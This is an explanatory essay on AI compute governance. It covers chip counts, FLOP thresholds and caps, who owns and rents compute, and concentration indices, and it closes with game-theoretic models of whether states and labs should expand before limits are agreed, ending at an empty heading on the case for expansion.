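# Governing AI compute and capability growth before any limits are agreed

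## What AI compute is and what a limit on it would restrict

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, and it is the largest single expense in building advanced AI. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist. Because the chips are physical objects and very few firms can make them, governments see compute as a way to observe and influence AI development. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and several governments attach legal duties to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. Some proposals go further and would limit compute outright, and the effect of such a limit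 would depend heavily on what it counts.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual point of reference. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. No single chip can train a leading model, so operators connect thousands of chips into a cluster, with links fast enough for them to work as one machine.

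A cluster can do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer feeds data through a model and keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and it often lasts weeks or months. Smaller rounds of training usually follow to make the model more useful or better behaved. Inference means running a trained model. For example, when someone asks a chatbot a question, the chips calculate an answer from weights that no longer change.

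Answering one query takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but AI models answer billions of queries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites company estimates from about 2021 that inference, the running of trained models, made up 80% to 90% of AI workloads (Nvidia), 90% (Amazon's cloud business) and 60% (Google). Those figures are old and cover all kinds of AI work, including web search and translation. The split between inference and training can be quite different at a frontier company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), research and training accounted for most of what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent on compute in 2025.

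An H100 can do either job. A count of somebody's chips therefore says little about what they are for.

### Units, and one conversion

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The compute used in a training run is measured in total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A training run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the developer achieves (the utilisation) and the length of the run.

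The compute used by 100,000 H100s running for 90 days depends on each chip's speed and on utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, where a teraFLOP is 10^12 operations. According to *H100* (2026), the University of Tübingen's specification page for users of its cluster, this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in suitably arranged data, and the speed halves without it. Large training runs do not normally use the shortcut, so the right speed is about 989 teraFLOP/s. This example assumes 40% utilisation.

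- Peak speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Speed achieved at 40% utilisation: 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Time: 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.78 × 10^6 seconds
- Total: about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30% utilisation the total falls to 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50% it rises to 3.8 × 10^26. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, the cluster performs about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days. Anyone who writes a limit in FLOP therefore has to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a higher-precision one.

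Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre in the world had the computing power of roughly 100,000 H100s in September 2024. It has also listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but developers often don't disclose the figure.

Chips differ in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity, by the H100's. A TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, instead defines the unit by "total processing performance", which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number (about 15,800 for an H100). The two methods mostly agree,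 because a chip usually runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long.

Both methods count arithmetic at its theoretical peak, but the speed of inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's page of hardware trends, *AI chips*, put growth in the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit arithmetic. A country that held its H100-equivalents constant could still run a good deal more AI by replacing old chips with ones that have better memory.

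### Why more compute has meant more capable models

The best evidence comes from scaling laws, which researchers find by training many models of different sizes and plotting the results. The usual measure for a language model is its loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next word. In its simplest form the law is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% would take ten times more again. The returns diminish but are predictable, and developers have been willing to pay for them. Frontier language models have used about five times more training compute each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute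 for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch estimate that attributes the growth in training compute to more chips (40%), longer runs (about 33%) and better chips (about 27%).

Loss does not directly measure useful skills. Sastry and colleagues caution that performance on particular tasks can jump in ways the smooth curve does not predict. Some researchers reply that the jumps partly reflect all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly right answer earns no credit. Either way, a developer can know how much compute a run will take without knowing what the model will be able to do.

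Besides compute, developers need data for the model to learn from, algorithms, and people with the skills to produce both and run the training. Algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the training method, determine how much the developer gets out of each operation. The researchers who developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as others before them. Better algorithms keep lowering the price of a given ability. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of that. Some powerful models also took relatively little compute to train. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer survey, that AlphaFold 2, which predicts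 the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. That is less than a thousandth of the operations in the worked example.

### Why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a few firms dominate its supply chain.

Large AI data centers can be detected because of their size. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 128 megawatts before any cooling. A site like that requires permits, a very large grid connection and a building that satellites can photograph. An operator could still hide it underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra cost. Photographs also don't show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or what they are computing.

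Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also rival because a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. A published algorithm is neither excludable nor rival. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

An inspector can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but nobody has a comparable measure for a research team's talent.

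Because the supply chain is so concentrated, a rule that bound a handful of companies would cover most new AI chips before anyone switched them on. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the specialised memory. The main exception is China's Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6% of the 2025 total by Epoch AI's count.

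Export controls are the nearest thing to a test of the theory, and the result is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American controls. Even the low figure would fill almost three clusters like the one in the example. Running clusters may be hard to hide, but chips can evidently be smuggled in transit, so a regulator who wants a complete count has to follow them from the factory onward. Several of the survey's authors worked at OpenAI, which Heim and colleagues themselves give as a reason for readers to be suspicious. The survey does not claim that every possible control would be wise, and it devotes a section to the risks, including threats to privacy and the concentration of power.

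### Four things a limit could restrict

"Limiting compute" can mean at least four different policies.

A limit on the chip stock would restrict how many H100-equivalents a firm or state may own or control. The stock is the easiest quantity for an outsider to check, but limiting it is the bluntest restriction, since the same ceiling covers frontier training, hospital software and safety research. It also would not fix the size of a training run, because half the chips running for twice as long perform the same number of operations. The world's stock is also very large compared with any one project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 100,000 chips in the example are half a percent of the total.

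A second approach is to limit the total computation, measured in FLOP, used in a single training run. This targets the most capable new models more directly and leaves ordinary computing alone. But a developer could keep buying chips, serve more customers, and run any number of smaller experiments that lead to better algorithms. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, the cluster in the example could complete a run of the maximum size about every 29 days, or twelve in a year. Lawyers would have to settle what counts as one run when a developer continues training an existing model. Verification is also harder, because the total depends on how the chips were used. Sastry and colleagues discuss one physical remedy, chips that can form fast connections with only a small number of others, but nobody had built such chips when they wrote.

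A limit could instead apply to how chips are used. Firms might keep all their chips but use no more than a certain share of the chips' time for capability research, the work of making AI systems more capable. The rest would go to serving customers or to safety work. Heim and colleagues observe that clusters serving customers exchange constant internet traffic, while clusters in training mostly read data stored on site. That difference would help an inspector tell training from inference, but not do much to distinguish capability research from safety research, since both can involve training very similar models. Such categories are hard to apply even in good faith. When Epoch AI tried to separate frontier AI work at Google DeepMind and Meta from the parent companies' ordinary business, such as recommending advertisements, it conceded that the separation was imprecise.

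Finally, a limit could prohibit models with certain dangerous capabilities, however much compute went into them. This is closest to what people are worried about, and it is the only one of these policies that would cover a small model with a dangerous speciality. However, scaling laws do not reliably predict particular skills, so a developer may discover that a model exceeds the limit only after training it, and may not discover this at all if the tests are poor. Much of the appeal of counting compute is that a regulator can do it before training starts.

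A party could respect any one of these limits to the letter while expanding in ways that the other three would have stopped.

### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies, while a compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company training a model with more compute than that had to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests, but could then continue. The cluster in the example would reach 10^26 operations on day 30 of its 90 days, and a cap set at that number would require the company to stop then.

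Licensing falls between a threshold and a cap. If a developer needs a licence to exceed a certain amount of compute, that amount is a threshold for developers who obtain the licence and a cap for those who do not. A cap on a total, such as all the chips in the world, also needs a rule for dividing the total among the parties. Export controls deny chips to particular buyers but do not limit how much everyone else may build, so they are neither a threshold nor a cap in this sense.

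As of December 2026, no binding international cap on AI compute exists, and no agreed rule allocates it among states or firms. Governments and companies that want to judge how much compute others hold, slow their own work or prepare for an agreement must therefore do so without either.

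## Who holds AI compute, and whether one holder's gain is another's loss

There is no public register of AI chips. The best figures come from outside analysts, above all Epoch AI, who estimate them from chip makers' sales, company accounts, customs records and press reports. The estimates can look contradictory, usually because analysts are counting different things.

### Who owns the chips, and where the chips are

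Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These five American companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly as its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

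These figures count chips sold since 2022, whether or not they are running. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025. Including them would bring China's share to about 9%.

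Counting by location gives a different result. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the Epoch data. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period, but a smaller share of the compute because its chips were weaker.

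Older figures often come from lists of known clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems that covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world total. From that kind of evidence, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%. Data centre counts are an even worse measure of AI compute, because they put Germany ahead of China, and nobody thinks Germany has more. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports Stanford University's count of data centres in 2025: 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China.

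The American lead over China is about 5 to 1 among known clusters, 7 to 1 in compute delivered, and at least 12 to 1 in chips owned, without counting American owners outside the big five. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates a lead of 21 to 49 times in compute produced in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The range depends on whether the Institute counts the speed of Nvidia's newer chips on 4-bit numbers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an analysis by the same institute that uses an American advantage of roughly 16 times in training compute. That figure is second-hand, and Heffernan's wording doesn't make clear whether it was measured or assumed.

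### Owning, renting and controlling

Two of the three largest users of compute at the frontier own very little of it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely register as owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much each lab used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

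| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI's place at the top is far from certain, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and products such as search. Epoch AI is fairly confident that the five labs together used less than half of the compute in operation. Much of the rest went to running smaller companies' models, recommending posts and advertisements, or generating images and audio.

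It is harder to determine who controls compute than who owns or uses it. According to Epoch AI's list of clusters in 2025, Oracle was expected to lease a large site in Abilene, Texas, and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. OpenAI would choose which jobs to run, but a company further up the chain could presumably cut off its access. Elsewhere, lenders hold chips as collateral, or outside investors own part of the data centre. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers. OpenAI shares the revenue but doesn't operate the hardware, and counting that compute as OpenAI's would raise its total by around 25%.

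Compute can also change hands without any chip changing owner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI developer xAI. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what SpaceX's own lab was using in December 2025. The deal would not have changed either company's total under a limit on ownership. A limit on use would have counted the transfer, but it would not count chips that a lab could rent next month.

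Governments face the same ambiguity. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) compares where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where they operate. It links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Companies based in Vietnam are linked to one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a headquarters nor a local operation is enough on its own to establish government control. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi is American by owner and Emirati by location, and both governments have some power over it.

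### Spending and the largest sites

Capital spending suggests who will hold compute in a year or two. In May 2026 the giant American technology companies planned to invest up to $725 billion that year, mostly in AI data centre equipment, according to The Business Times' *China earns US$500 million per hour from exports supercharged by AI*. By October, Heffernan was citing a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for the five hyperscalers, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These sums include buildings and some non-AI equipment, and the American companies spend part of the money abroad.

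Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds from national accounts that American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre shells reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024. The pace may not last. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which the five companies' infrastructure spending grows by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on reserves to continue the buildout.

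Which AI data centre ranks as the largest depends on whether size is measured by power or by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026 with about 1,037 megawatts of operating IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824. But Epoch AI also calls Colossus 2 the largest by computing capacity, since chips differ in how much they calculate per watt. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. These rankings go out of date quickly, because the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 calculation.

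### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure concentration in two ways. The top-four share is the combined share of the four largest holders. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every holder's percentage share, which gives large holders extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and n holders of equal size score 10,000 ÷ n. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

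Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google owned 25% of AI compute, Meta about 11%, and the five hyperscalers together 71%. That leaves 35% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. For illustration, we assume that these three owned 16%, 12% and 7% respectively, and that 29 small holders owned the other 29%, with 1% each.

- Top-four share: 25 + 16 + 12 + 11 = 64%
- HHI: 625 + 256 + 144 + 121 + 49 + 29 = 1,224

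The invented split doesn't matter much. Epoch AI names Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners, and any division that keeps Oracle fifth and Google first gives an HHI between about 1,180 and 1,500. The choice of what to count as a holder matters far more:

| Holders counted | Top-four share | HHI | Equal holders with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of all AI chips sold, end of 2025 (partly illustrative) | 64% | 1,224 | about 8 |
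| Users, as a share of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, December 2025 | at least 34% | at least 325 | at most 31 |
| The five frontier labs, compared only with each other, December 2025 | 90% | 2,219 | 4 or 5 |
| Countries, by compute delivered from 2022 to mid-2026 | over 82% | about 5,300 | about 2 |

The figures for users are minimums because they include only the five labs, and Google's advertising business or a large Chinese company may also belong on the list. The users row could support a claim that compute is widely spread, and the last row a claim that two countries hold nearly all of it. The comparison among the five labs is probably the most relevant to an agreement between frontier developers. However, the index counts Anthropic and Google as independent holders, although Anthropic runs many of its models on Google's chips.

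### In what sense compute is rival

Sastry and colleagues' distinction between rival chips and non-rival algorithms has a precedent in the economist Paul Romer's 1990 theory of growth, which he built on the observation that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Chip-hours can't be shared this way. Cloud companies do divide a chip between customers, but each customer then gets fewer operations. An idle chip comes closest to an exception, because a second user can borrow it with almost no loss to its owner, but chips were not sitting idle in 2026, when demand exceeded supply.

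Unlike chips, a trained model can be copied. Anyone with the weights can copy them as often as they like, and the developer loses only its exclusivity. Even when the weights stay secret, another developer can copy a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the first one's answers. The Institute for Progress analysis that Heffernan relays finds that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would put American developers about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that distillation erases roughly half of that lead. If this is right, a good part of what American chips produced in those months benefited competitors who had never used the chips. Running a copied model still takes compute, though, so a country with few chips can serve few users however good its weights are.

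Over several years, compute isn't zero-sum, because manufacturers can make more. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped around 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025, even including the median estimate of smuggled chips.

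Over a period of several months, one holder's gain in compute can be another's loss. In May 2026, *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called chip production a binding constraint because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* traces the bottlenecks of 2025 to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and to advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. Factories could make enough of the processors themselves. By October 2026, Heffernan's *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (2026) had added electricity, transformers and grid connections to the list. Once a memory maker has sold its whole output for the year, it can fill an extra order from one customer only by supplying less to another. The hourly rental price of a GPU, the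 kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells, rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

New supply also reaches some buyers sooner than others. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Most of the growth in world supply is therefore unavailable to a Chinese lab that cannot buy from Nvidia.

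Even with unlimited supply, competitors would care about their relative position. Chinese companies' compute grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. Their share of the world total still fell. In a more extreme, hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year while the total triples. After five years they have more than 80%, and everyone else has nearly 50 times as much compute as before but a far smaller share. Whether everyone else is better off depends on what they use it for. A hospital that reads scans would be much better off, but a rival lab probably couldn't compete.

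### Dividing a resource and containing a risk

Suppose Google and Microsoft both want the same 100,000 chips. Only one can have them all, and a price, an auction or a quota can settle which. Now suppose the winner uses the chips to train a model that helps criminals break into hospital networks. The harm falls on patients, who weren't competing for the chips. Splitting the chips evenly between the companies would not have protected those patients, and it might have made things worse if it left two companies able to train such a model instead of one.

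The first case involves dividing a rival good, so the rules for it concern shares. The second is an externality, a cost that one party's activity imposes on others, so the rules for it have to concern the activity. A government can regulate the activity without deciding how many chips each party should have, by requiring tests before a developer trains or releases a model, making developers pay for damage, limiting the size of training runs, or slowing the growth of the whole industry.

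People confuse the two problems partly because rival states face both at once. When the United States adds a million chips, China loses relative position and is also exposed to any accidents or misuse that follow. A treaty that fixed the ratio of American to Chinese compute at today's 7 to 1 would address the loss of position, but both countries could still expand without limit, and the danger from accidents could keep rising. A common safety standard would not address the loss of position, because China could be certain that American systems were safe and still fear what a much stronger rival might do with them.

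A cap on total compute ties the problem of limiting harm to the problem of dividing compute, because it turns a growing supply into a fixed one that somebody has to share out. That is a reason to be clear about which harm a cap is meant to prevent. If a simple rule on testing or on the size of training runs would contain the danger, governments could avoid the dispute over shares.

### Is concentration good or bad?

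The main argument for concentrated ownership is that it makes oversight easier. Five companies, all headquartered in one country, own 71% of the chips, so an inspector can reach most of the world's compute by dealing with a few companies. Agreements are also easier with fewer parties, because five firms form only 10 pairs that must trust each other, while thirty form 435. Concentrated ownership also doesn't keep newcomers out entirely, since OpenAI became perhaps the world's largest user of compute for frontier AI on rented machines.

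This advantage may not last. An older CNAS forecast projected that rising training costs would produce an oligopoly at the frontier, but that the cost of reaching any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold within five years. If that is roughly right, the few companies an inspector watches will be the first to build a dangerous capability, but others will follow. Overseeing those few gives time to prepare, which helps only if someone uses it.

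The main economic worry is market power. Companies that rent out compute often compete with their customers. Google sells chip time to Anthropic while DeepMind builds rival models, and SpaceX does the same with a lab of its own. In a shortage, a supplier can raise prices or serve its own lab first. Large customers can protect themselves with long contracts or by using several suppliers, as Anthropic does. University researchers mostly can't, and CNAS warns that rising chip costs may price them out. Industry's share of known AI supercomputing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures quoted by Human Progress. Those figures cover only known clusters, but the others are unlikely to be mostly academic.

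*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), cites a University of Oxford analysis which found that only 32 countries host the data centres that advanced AI development needs, and more than 150 have none. American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A Kenyan university can rent computing power from them, but a foreign company sets the terms and a foreign government can change them. Political power is harder to measure, but a government whose economy relies on an investment boom worth 2.5% of GDP has an obvious reason to hesitate before slowing it.

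Concentration of compute already excludes outsiders and subjects them to market power, while having few parties to oversee is a benefit only if somebody oversees them. Some of this exclusion can be fixed without adding developers at the frontier. Renting 10,000 H100-equivalents for public research would take 0.05% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. That would greatly expand what most universities can do, but it would be only a tenth of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier worked example.

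## Deciding whether to expand before limits are agreed

A government or company that expects a limit on compute still has to decide what to build this year. It can expand, hold back alone, or hold back only if its rivals do the same. Holding back can mean buying fewer chips, or keeping the chips and training smaller models on them. The result depends on what its rivals do, and they face the same decision.

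### Two games

Suppose two states choose at the same time whether to build more compute or hold at their present level. This table uses invented numbers to show how much one state values the result of its choice. The rival's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival holds | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 3 | 1 |
| **Build** | 4 | 2 |

A state that builds gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival builds. Building is therefore better whatever the rival does, and trust doesn't help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by building. Both states build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

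Now change two of the numbers, so that joint restraint is worth 4 and building alone is worth 3.

| | Rival holds | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 4 | 1 |
| **Build** | 3 | 2 |

In this version, known as an assurance game or stag hunt, each state does best by matching its rival. Let p be the probability that the rival holds:

- Holding is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

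Holding is better when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is greater than one half. A state that sees a 40% chance of the other holding expects 2.2 from holding and 2.4 from building, so it builds. Two governments that both prefer joint restraint can end up building only because each doubts the other.

Holding requires more trust when the outcome of holding alone is worse. If holding alone were worth −1 instead of 1, because the rival's lead might be permanent, holding would be the better choice only when p exceeded three quarters.

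Which game a state is in depends on the value it places on a lead (L) and the harm it expects to suffer from its own build-up (D). Building alone beats joint restraint when L is greater than D. L exceeds D by one point in the prisoner's dilemma above, and D exceeds L by one point in the assurance game. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a better fighter aircraft will put L high and D low, since a fighter mostly endangers the other side. If they instead expect developers to lose control of their systems, they will put D high and probably L low, because a lead in something you can't control is worth little.

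A side that believes expansion endangers everyone is justified in holding back from expanding alone only if the danger it would add outweighs the position it would lose. If its rival is building anyway, much of the danger already exists, and holding back removes only the part that a second builder would add.

The two sides may also have different payoffs. If Washington has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and Beijing has assurance payoffs, Washington builds whatever Beijing does, and Beijing builds because it expects Washington to. Reassuring Washington about Chinese intentions would not change this. Washington would hold back only if it changed its estimate of the danger, or of what a lead is worth.

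### Holding back on condition

A promise to hold for as long as the rival holds can lead both sides to hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each can see what the other is doing. If the rival builds, the side that made the promise builds too and gets 2, the same as it would have got without the promise. If the rival has made the same promise, both hold and each gets 3.

Detecting cheating quickly matters more than detecting it perfectly. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma apply to each quarter, and two states intend to hold back for two years. One starts building in secret, and the other notices after k quarters and starts building too. The cheat gets 4 per quarter until it is noticed and 2 per quarter afterwards, a total of 4k + 2(8 − k), or 16 + 2k. It would have got 24 if both had held back. The cheat therefore comes out ahead only if the secret lasts more than four quarters,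 half the period. This is encouraging for detecting new construction, but less so for detecting a company that switches existing chips from serving customers to training, which satellites can't see. The calculation also fails if a few months of secret work would give the cheat a decisive lead, because later retaliation would then not matter.

A company that holds back alone faces an extra difficulty when chips are scarce. If it gives up an order for 100,000 chips, the supplier sells them to the next customer in the queue, which may well be the company's closest competitor, and the total number of chips stays the same. A company that wants to slow the frontier by itself would do better to buy the chips and limit its own training. A government can restrain every company in its territory at once, so it faces this problem only abroad.

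### A model of racing and safety

In the two games, danger is a fixed part of the payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead examines how careful competitors will choose to be.

In one model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

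A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so at μ = 2 it closes half the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

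In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because a team that will probably lose has little to protect by being careful.

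The outcome is different when every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

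Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1: 2 teams | 5 teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a good deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

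A race in which no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, is never more dangerous than one in which teams have some information, and in most cases it is strictly safer. The risk is often highest when all capabilities are public, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners. But with two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

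I don't think this is an argument against publishing how much compute everyone holds, although it reads as one if taken literally. The information in the model is about capability, and the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore agreements between teams. In the assurance game, a state needs to know that its rival is holding back before it can safely do the same.

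Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they left out: uncertainty about capabilities and about how safe a system is, enmity that varies between pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds over time. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a government regulator. The discussion also raised the possibility that a system must be safe in some respects to be useful, in which case precautions would not always slow a team down.

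The model's biggest omission for this question is that teams can't choose their capability, for example by buying more chips. Its formula for the case with full information suggests what would happen if they could. If the leader's extra compute widens its lead from 0.3 to 0.5, the risk at maximum enmity falls from 70% to 50%. If the second team then catches up by the same amount, the risk returns to 70% and both have paid for the chips. If only the second team expands, the risk rises above 70%. This extends the model and is not one of its results, but it explains why people who agree about the danger can disagree about building, since expansion may make a leader more cautious if it stays ahead but has no such benefit if a rival matches it.

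### The case for expansion

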